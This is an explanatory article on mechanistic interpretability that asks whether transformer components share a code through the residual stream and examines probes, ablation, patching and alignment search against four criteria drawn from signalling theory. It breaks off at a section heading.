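# Do the components of a neural network communicate in a shared code?

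## How the parts of a transformer affect one another

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that might come next. It contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads and many more neurons. Each adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to a common running total, and later heads and neurons compute from that total. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often describe this as communication between components, where a component is an attention head, a layer of neurons or a single neuron. They disagree about how far the comparison goes. The vectors might form a shared code, a fixed vocabulary whose items have a definite meaning and affect many components in a similar way, or they might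 follow many separate conventions that each apply to only a few components.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because researchers have studied it closely. It has twelve layers, each consisting of twelve attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer of 3,072 neurons. If the current token is "Barack", the model looks up its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every component then computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding compares the final vector with a stored vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary to score that token as the next one.

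In a transformer with no layers, the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) find in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that such a model can at best learn how often one token directly follows another. This is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but any prediction that depends on text before the current token has to come from vectors that components add between the embedding and the unembedding.

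At a given position, then, the input to any component is

$$x = \text{embedding} + \text{position} + \sum_{c\ \text{earlier}} \Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the vector that the earlier component $c$ added there. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the sum in this form, and it is exact. The position term exists only in models such as GPT-2 that learn a vector for each position. Models with rotary embeddings, the Pythia family among them, bring position in during the attention calculation instead and have no such term.

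A writer is a component that adds a vector to the stream, and a reader is a later component whose input depends on that vector. These terms are shorthand for arithmetic. A writer adds whatever its output weights produce, and a reader multiplies the stream by its input weights. The reader receives only the sum, with nothing to mark which component added which part. An investigator who has recorded every $\Delta_c$ can split the sum back into its parts, but a head in layer 8 has no such record. If one writer adds a vector and another adds its negative, every later reader computes exactly what it would have computed if neither had written anything.

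Readers differ in which directions they respond to. A direction is an axis of the 768-dimensional space, and it need not line up with any one of the 768 numbers. Multiplication by weights is linear, so each write contributes separately to the reader's result, in proportion to how well its direction matches the reader's weights. A write at right angles to all of a reader's input directions contributes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights and treat the product as "virtual weights" connecting the two, however many layers lie between. Composition scores, discussed later with the view that components use their own channels, are based on this product.

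Layer normalisation complicates reading because it rescales the stream vector before each read. Wang shows that most of this operation can be folded into the reader's fixed weights, leaving one factor per position, $1/\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is the spread of the numbers in the stream vector. A write of a given size therefore has less effect on the reader where the rest of the stream is large. The factor is the same for all writes at a position, so their relative strengths don't change.

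The stream also has no natural axes. If you rotated the whole space and every weight matrix to match, the model would behave identically. The 417th number in the vector therefore means nothing in particular. Anyone looking for a vocabulary has to look for directions, and the architecture doesn't provide a list of candidates.

A vector added by one component persists unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in 2021 that some heads and neurons do this by responding to a direction and writing its negative, perhaps to free up room.

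Hyper-connections, a newer alternative to the standard design described so far, keep several residual streams side by side and mix them through learned matrices between layers. A later component therefore no longer receives a plain sum of earlier writes. *mHC* (2025) presents a version that constrains the mixing, because unconstrained mixing can amplify or shrink signals without limit as layers accumulate. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind with four streams, and they note that most interpretability techniques assume there is only one.

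### Attention heads

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses one set of weights to determine where the information comes from and another to determine what it copies.

The query and key weights handle the "where". At the current position the head multiplies the stream by its query weights to get a query, and at each available position (the current one and those before it) it multiplies the stream by its key weights to get a key. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. The value and output weights handle the "what". The head multiplies the stream at each position by its value weights, averages the results using the fractions, multiplies the average by its output weights and adds the outcome to the stream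 at the current position. In symbols, the write at position $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

with $A_{ij}$ the fraction that position $i$ gives to position $j$.

Elhage and colleagues found that the separation between the two operations causes errors in small one-layer models. A head can learn that "keep" earlier in the text makes "mind" likely after "in", and "bay" likely after "at". But it copies the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at", so if it raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

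Each attention head also reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a head's queries, keys and values each have 64 dimensions, while the stream has 768.

A vector written by an earlier component can affect a later attention head through the head's query, keys or values. A change to the query or a key alters where the head attends, while a change to a value alters what it copies. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on changes to their keys. Suppose a passage contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. At "Obama", an earlier head has written a vector into the stream recording that the previous token was "Barack". The induction head's key weights turn that vector into a key that matches its query at the second "Barack", so it copies "Obama" forward. The induction head uses the vector to locate "Obama" but does not copy the vector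 itself. So even a single head can use a vector in more than one way, depending on which of the head's weights are applied to it.

### Neurons

An MLP neuron is simpler and works at one position. In the older design, it has one read direction $r$ and one write direction $w$. It computes the dot product $r \cdot x$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(r \cdot x)\,w$ to the stream. For example, $g$ can be ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, plus a constant.

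*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives a widely used interpretation of this arithmetic. It conjectures that training makes the read direction a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the write direction a value that represents which tokens tend to follow that pattern. The formula would hold for any weights, including random ones, but this interpretation is about trained weights.

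Llama, OLMo, Gemma and other recent models use gated neurons, which have two read directions, a gate and a linear input. The neuron passes the gate's reading through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the linear input's reading. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate responds to "a verb comes next" and whose linear input and output both lie along the direction for the token "review". When the stream points towards a verb, the neuron pushes it further towards "review" if it already points that way and further away if it points away, so the neuron can make opposite contributions along one write direction.

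Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' read and write directions across twelve models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to write more of what they respond to, while in later layers they tend to remove it. This finding depends only on the angles between weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze find it helpful to think of the directions as concepts, but they say their classification does not require it. A network can read and write in an orderly way without the directions having any meaning that a person could state.

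### More features than dimensions

A feature is a direction that researchers take to represent one property of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) loosely define features as properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit this definition is slightly circular. They also considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input or as properties that people can understand.

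The stream has little room for features. Halfway through a fifty-layer transformer, by the 2021 paper's estimate, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers contain as many again. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. As a result, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too, which is called interference.

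The 2022 paper demonstrates this in a small network that has to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones on separate axes and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stores all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

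The arithmetic of the pentagon is easy to check. Take five arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart, and read each feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with its arrow:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, its two neighbours also appear weakly present. A reader can filter them out by subtracting 0.31 and setting anything negative to zero, as a negative bias and a ReLU do in the network that Elhage and colleagues trained. This leaves only feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the same filter fails. Their two arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2, so the reader detects feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. No later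 processing can repair this, because "1 and 3" and "a weak 2" are the same vector. The arrangement works only because such collisions are rare. If each feature is independently present one time in ten, two or more are present together about 8% of the time.

A real residual stream can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. But the demonstration used tiny networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. Two directions may overlap slightly because space is limited, so a component that writes to one can appear connected to a component that reads from the other, even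 though the connection serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such accidental connections as a central issue for anyone trying to move from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model in general.

### Tools for studying the stream

Four tools recur in the research. All of them work on activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one input to the next.

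A dictionary is a learned list of features. Researchers use it to write each activation as a sum of a few features. They usually learn the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation from as few features as it can, or a transcoder, which also uses as few features as it can but rebuilds an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the residual stream, but not that any component uses it.

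In ablation, an investigator removes part of an activation and measures how the output changes. Peng and colleagues set that part to zero. Wang instead sets a head's internal result to its average over many texts, which removes the information specific to the current text but keeps the head's usual contribution.

Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run, often on a prompt that differs by a single word. If the output moves towards what the other prompt would have produced, the inserted part carried information that later components use.

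Results from interventions like these can contradict those from comparing activations alone. Peng and colleagues removed two streams at once from their four-stream model and then restored one of them. Streams 1 and 3 held fairly similar representations, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average, compared with 67% for stream 1.

### A channel and a vocabulary

The idea that components communicate goes back to the 2021 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues called the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. It is safe to say that the layers are connected this way, but that does not imply that they share a code. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that they do: layers can send different information to different layers by using different subspaces (sets of directions taken together), and each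 attention head writes to such a small subspace that heads can easily use separate ones and never interact. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 analysis of two language models, describes what looks like layers communicating selectively, by writing features into subspaces of very few dimensions that later layers read.

Components can share a channel without sharing a language, just as one telephone cable can carry Finnish, Portuguese and fax tones. Whether the residual stream carries one language, many or none depends on whether the same vectors recur with the same meaning, whether many components write them and respond to them, whether the network itself determines what they mean, and whether its behaviour depends on them.

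## What would show that there is a shared code

Researchers can easily find directions in a residual stream that vary with something in the text, but it is harder to say when such a direction belongs to a shared code. Philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before transformers existed, and their accounts of signals and meaning help specify what calling a direction part of a shared code requires. Experiments can test some of these requirements much better than others.

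### Information without meaning

The least demanding notion of a message comes from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. A vector $h$ carries information about a property $Z$ if seeing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the vector, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all texts are French and half are English, there is one bit of uncertainty about a text's language. The stream carries the whole bit if its component along some direction is positive for every French text and negative for every English text. If the sign is right for only 90% of the texts in each language, the stream carries about 0.53 bits.

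This quantity measures correlation, so the language of the text carries exactly as much information about the vector as the vector does about the language. The same direction will also correlate with accented letters, the word "le" and mentions of Paris, and the formula doesn't determine which of these the direction means. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the same problem with a red face, which may go with sunburn, exertion or overheating.

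### Signalling games

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which signals acquire meaning. A sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and performs one of two acts. Both players get 1 point if the receiver performs act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2, and 0 otherwise.

The sender has four strategies. It can send a different signal in each state, which it can do in two ways, or send the same signal in both states, which it can also do in two ways. The receiver also has four strategies, so there are sixteen pairs. Two pairs always succeed, and Lewis called these signalling systems. In one, the sender sends signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, and the receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 and to signal 2 with act 2. In the other, the two signals are swapped.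 Two more pairs always fail, because the sender follows one system and the receiver follows the other. The remaining twelve succeed half the time. Signal 1 means state 1 in one system and state 2 in the other, so its meaning depends on how both players use it.

In one of the twelve pairs, the sender uses a different signal in each state but the receiver performs act 1 regardless. The signal carries a full bit of information about the state and none about the act. An eavesdropper could learn the state perfectly from the signal, even though the signal has no effect on what the receiver does.

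Lewis explained how rational players who know a lot about each other could maintain such a system. Brian Skyrms, also a philosopher, replaced rationality with evolution and trial-and-error learning. His version of the games fits networks better because components have no intentions. Training adjusts the weights of writers and readers together to reduce a single measure of error, and this shared objective is the counterpart to the common interest that Lewis assumed.

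Such a process may not end in a signalling system. It can end in a pooling equilibrium, where the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, so neither gains by changing alone. Skyrms, in *Signals*, reports that these equilibria are unstable when the states are equally likely, but that a population can get stuck in one when they are not. For example, if state 1 occurs nine times in ten, a receiver who always performs act 1 is right 90% of the time without any signal. Most properties of a text are rare, so training may not produce a signal for each of them.

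Success in the game also does not require a common language. If three separate pairs of players learn the game, and each pair is equally likely to settle on either system, all three end up with the same one only a quarter of the time. Pressure to agree arises when the pairs overlap, for example when one sender has several receivers. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) extends the games to such cases.

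Messages can work without forming a vocabulary of parts that each have their own meaning. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that standard learners can coordinate successfully on messages with several parts and still fail to keep the information that a part carries by itself. A whole activation vector might likewise have the right effect without dividing into separately meaningful parts.

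### Readers and errors

In the games, the theorist lists the states in advance. Nobody has made such a list for the residual stream, so the direction in the earlier example could stand for French, for accented letters or for "le".

Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that the content of a signal depends on its consumer, the system that responds to it. Her proposal is a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which meaning depends on biological function. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* explains it with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. On Millikan's view, the first call is about leopards because running into trees is the appropriate response to a leopard. The second is about eagles and the third about snakes for the same reason.

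Millikan's account also explains how a signal can be wrong. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, claims this as an advantage of teleosemantic theories over their rivals. If monkeys sometimes give the eagle call for vultures, a theory based on correlation alone seems to imply that the call means "eagle or vulture". On Millikan's account it means "eagle", and the monkeys are sometimes mistaken. Similarly, suppose a direction is active for both French and Occitan text, and every later component that reads it makes French words more likely. The way those components use the direction is a reason to say that it means "French" and is wrong when it is active for Occitan.

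Networks don't have to survive, so survival can't determine which of their responses are appropriate. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses a task instead, defined as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

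One of Harding's examples shows why the possibility of error matters. BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. True or not, this explanation makes sense only if an activation can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the error condition. It argues that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success within a task, so accuracy and error alone explain little. It also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. This second objection matters more for a shared code, because an item of vocabulary should keep its meaning when the task changes. Error is still a useful check, because if nothing the network did could count as a mistake about French,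 it would be hard to say what makes the direction mean "French".

### The four criteria

A shared code has to meet four criteria. Fixedness means that the same signal recurs across contexts and stands for the same thing each time, as it does in a signalling system. Sharing means that several writers produce the signal and several readers respond to it. Separate pairs of players can communicate without meeting this criterion. Determinacy means that facts about the network, including how its readers respond, settle what the signal means, regardless of which labels the investigator happened to try. Use means that the readers' behaviour depends on the signal.

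A signal can meet some of these criteria and not others. For example, a signal written by only one component and read by only one other may meet every criterion except sharing. Some critics, discussed later, doubt that activations encode anything.

### Two writers and two readers

Use is easy to confuse with the mere presence of information. Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. Writer A adds $a\,(1,\,0)$ and writer B adds $b\,(0.6,\,0.8)$, where the numbers $a$ and $b$ are their messages. The stream holds the sum:

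$$x = a\,(1,\,0) + b\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (a + 0.6b,\; 0.8b)$$

Reader 1 reads along $(1,\,0)$ and so receives $a + 0.6b$. Reader 2 reads along $(0,\,1)$ and receives $0.8b$. Now compare two pairs of messages:

| Messages | Stream | Reader 1 receives | Reader 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 0$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| $a = 0.4,\ b = 1$ | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |

A probe separates the two states perfectly, for instance by checking whether the second number is above 0.4. Reader 1 receives 1 both times, so it computes the same result from this input in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the stream carries one bit about which occurred, and only reader 2 receives it.

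If you delete reader 2, the stream stays the same and an investigator can still use the probe to tell the two states apart perfectly. But the difference between the states no longer affects anything, because no remaining component of the network can read it.

The investigator can not only separate the two states but also recover both messages exactly from any state with two linear probes, since $b = x_2/0.8$ and $a = x_1 - 0.75\,x_2$. Neither reader computes $a$. Reader 1 does respond to writer A, because changing $a$ from 1 to 0.4 while $b$ stays at 0 changes its input from 1 to 0.4. But its input is $a + 0.6b$, which mixes A's message with B's, so any pair of messages with $a + 0.6b = 1$, such as $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$, has the same effect on it.

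### Probes and control tasks

Harding uses Shannon's information theory to argue for probes. A probe's average cross-entropy loss is never lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the property $Z$ that remains once the activations $h are known, so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry information about the property.

But this guarantee means little, because if every input produces its own distinct activation vector, anything that can be extracted from the text can also be extracted from the vector, as *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) notes. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the property on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, introduced a way to estimate how much of the result comes from the probe.

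A control task replaces the real labels with random ones. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the investigator assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary. "Walk" might become an adverb, and it stays an adverb wherever it occurs. The investigator then trains the same kind of probe on the relabelled text, where it can succeed only by memorising which word got which tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the worry behind this: a probe can score well on the real task in the same way, by learning that "walk" is usually a verb without using anything about its role in the sentence. The measure of interest is selectivity:

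$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes with a hidden layer and were more selective, which is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes.

Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. Control tasks rely on the activations containing nothing that helps with random labels. But if the activations preserve the identity of each word, a probe can learn a random tag for each word much more easily.

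The choice of control also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore gives every activation from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by averages of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

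*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as evidence that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means only that the information is present in an accessible form. But high selectivity doesn't show that any component reads the information, since a probe of the two-writer stream could be highly selective even with reader 2 deleted. Probes are more useful for testing fixedness, because an investigator can train one on news articles and test it on computer code. If the probe fails on the computer code, the direction does not carry the same information in both. If it succeeds, the investigator still doesn't know which components, if any, read the direction.

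### Ablation

To find out whether the network uses information, an investigator has to intervene on the network. Harding proposes reducing the information an activation carries about a property, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the network does worse on the task. It is hard both to reduce this information and to leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Reducing the information depends on how later components decode it, and no one knows that. A message is informative only relative to some way of decoding it, so removing what one probe picks up may leave the network's own route intact. Harding's answer is to use a whole set of plausible probes as stand-ins. An intervention $a$ qualifies only if it makes every successful probe $g$ in this set less certain:

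$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

She suggests restricting the set to linear probes and to the smallest ones that work, but leaves open a full account of which probes belong in it.

The other difficulty is that one activation carries information about many properties. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", the missing verb should be "waves". If an investigator ablates the information about which nouns are singular and the model then gives "wave" a higher probability than "waves", the model might have relied on that information. But if the ablation also damaged the information about which noun is the subject, that damage could have caused the error instead.

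In the two-writer example, suppose an investigator tries to remove writer B's message by removing everything in the stream that lies along B's direction, $(0.6,\,0.8)$. When $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, writer B has added nothing, but the procedure still changes the stream from $(1,\,0)$ to $(0.64,\,-0.48)$. Reader 1 now receives 0.64 instead of 1, and reader 2 receives a negative number, which neither pair of messages in the table produces. The directions overlap, so ablating B's direction also removes part of A's message. Subtracting only what B wrote would avoid this, but the experiment would then test the writer and would not show whether the direction means the same thing when another component writes it.

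Ablation can also miss a signal that the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work in which components that normally do nothing on a task became active after researchers ablated another component. If such a backup takes over, the output may barely change even though the network had been using the ablated signal.

### Patching

Patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run, so it can add information, whereas ablation removes it. If an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the landmark's location to later components. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance after ablation, because many changes make a model worse but few make it give a specific different answer.

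To patch a single direction $v$ of length one, the investigator replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the readings of the two activations along $v$, the result is

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can produce exactly the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units hold $(x,\,0,\,x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it stays at zero on every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

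Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1,\,1,\,0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The runs differ along $v$ only because the first unit differs, and the patch spreads that difference equally over the first and second units. The hidden vector changes from $(1,\,0,\,1)$ to $(3,\,2,\,1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. An investigator who saw only the output would conclude that $v$ carries the input through the network, but the third unit actually carries it, and that unit still holds 1.

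### Learned alignments

Nobody would choose that direction by hand, but an automated search might find it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the best-known search method, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network carries out and searches for the subspace that acts as one of the algorithm's variables.

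Suppose a network must output "yes" if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. One candidate algorithm works out whether the left pair is equal, stores the answer, and compares it with whether the right pair is equal. If both pairs are equal and you overwrite the stored answer with "unequal" from a run on another input, the output should change from "yes" to "no". DAS uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to learn a rotation of the network's activation space such that swapping a chosen set of the rotated coordinates between two runs has this effect. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

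The 2023 paper found perfect alignments for both equality and lexical entailment, a relation between the meanings of two words. But the entailment subspace could be decomposed into parts that represented the identities of the words, so a perfect score did not show whether the subspace was better described as representing the relation or the words themselves. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later extended the method so that gradient descent also chooses how many dimensions the variable occupies.

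Makelov and colleagues tested whether DAS finds dormant pathways in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right continuation is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal through their queries and attend to the other name. It also found that an MLP layer between these two groups of heads contributed little.

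DAS found a direction in that MLP layer anyway. Makelov and colleagues measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would remove the preference and anything higher would reverse it. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%, while patching only the learned direction reduced it by 46.7%. The layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

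In the residual stream, the same method gave a direction that passed this test. Its effect was 140.7% before a similar removal and 127.5% after. The researchers also derived a direction from how the reading heads' attention responds to changes in the stream, without searching for an effect on the output. Patching along that direction had an effect of 111.5%. These results are good evidence for a signal that particular heads use, and part of that evidence comes from the reading heads.

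Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to the third unit of the three-unit network, the unit that everyone agrees carries the input. In this network, too, some combinations of hidden values have no effect on the output. Removing the part of the third unit's direction that lies among those combinations leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and patching along this keeps only 20% of the effect. The output becomes 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct unit fails the test. Wu and colleagues conclude that the supposed illusions are simply facts about the geometry of activations.

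They also doubted that Makelov and colleagues had found anything in the MLP layer. Patching the learned direction there changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, whereas their own work on a larger model, Alpaca, had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference halfway every time is important even if it never changes the answer alone.

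The reply is right about the three-unit network, and the original paper partly concedes this in a footnote: after a suitable rotation of the hidden units, the "illusory" direction takes over the role of the faithful one. This argument is less convincing for GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The two sides may be closer than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, is listed as a co-author of the 2024 version of the original paper. The use criterion depends on whether later components respond to a vector in ordinary runs, and a patch that opens a dormant pathway shows only that they could respond to it.

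Simple checks don't settle this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares patching a learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. The learned direction had the larger effect both in the MLP layer (46.7% against −8%), where this looks suspicious, and in the residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), where the direction had been validated. Checking for unnaturally large changes doesn't help either, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations.

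### Alignments that fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the theory of causal abstraction behind it also allows nonlinear maps. In that theory, a network implements an algorithm if some map between their states makes interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, nearly any network meets this condition for nearly any algorithm.

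The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, such as all finite strings of text, and that the network solves the task. It also assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. Finally, it assumes that the network is large enough for its layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can then identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that yields the required output, so the map itself performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

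Experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map, instead of a rotation, and applied it to Pythia language models on the same kind of name task. The algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the names. The map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves its task.

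However, the maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Testing on new material can therefore rule out many spurious alignments. Sutter and colleagues also observed that linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely over the course of training, but they admitted that they could not turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

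Linear maps are partly justified for communication between components, because every reader's first operation on the stream, apart from normalisation, is linear. A single reader can therefore only pick out directions. This justification doesn't extend to groups of readers, because many neurons together can compute a nonlinear function of the stream. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), as of August 2025 no one had found a variable that a pretrained large language model demonstrably used and represented nonlinearly, although there were examples in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear encoding stronger than this suggests.

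*Parasite Features* (2026) indicates that restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough. It describes linear maps that combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable under test. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations fail on the harder tasks, and the more general linear maps that succeed there are more likely to find such spurious variables. The trade-off that Sutter and colleagues found between linear and nonlinear maps therefore also occurs among linear maps.

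*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables, penalising maps that assume away real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It says that these safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if the network and the algorithm agree exactly under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't reveal where in the network each variable is, which an investigator needs to know to work out what a particular direction means.

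### Matching the tests to the criteria

These experiments test sharing the least, because most of them measure the model's final output, which a single reader may be enough to change. Path patching can test sharing by delivering a replacement vector to one chosen component while every other component receives its usual input. In the two-writer example, replacing the state $(1,\,0)$ with $(1,\,0.8)$ changes reader 2's output when the replacement goes to reader 2, but has no effect when it goes to reader 1. Showing that a code is shared requires finding such a change in many readers, and for the same signal from several writers. Swapping J-lens directions, described later with the view that only a small part is broadcast, is another form of patching.

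| Criterion | Probe with a control task | Ablation | Patching | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixedness | Good evidence if a probe trained in one context works in others | Weak, because similar damage can have different causes | Good evidence if the same vector has the same effect in many contexts | Good evidence if the map works on new material, such as unseen names |
| Sharing | None, because no reader takes part | Some, if measured at each reader; backup components can hide it | Good evidence if the patch goes to one reader at a time, from several writers | Little, because the score usually depends only on the final output |
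| Determinacy | None, because correlated labels fit equally well | Little, because correlated properties disappear together | Some, because the readers' responses narrow down the meaning | Some with a restricted map; almost none with an unrestricted one |
| Use | None | Good evidence, unless the ablation causes unrelated damage or a backup takes over | Good evidence, unless the patch opens a dormant pathway | As for patching, with a greater risk because the search rewards any pathway that works |

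## The view that features are a common vocabulary

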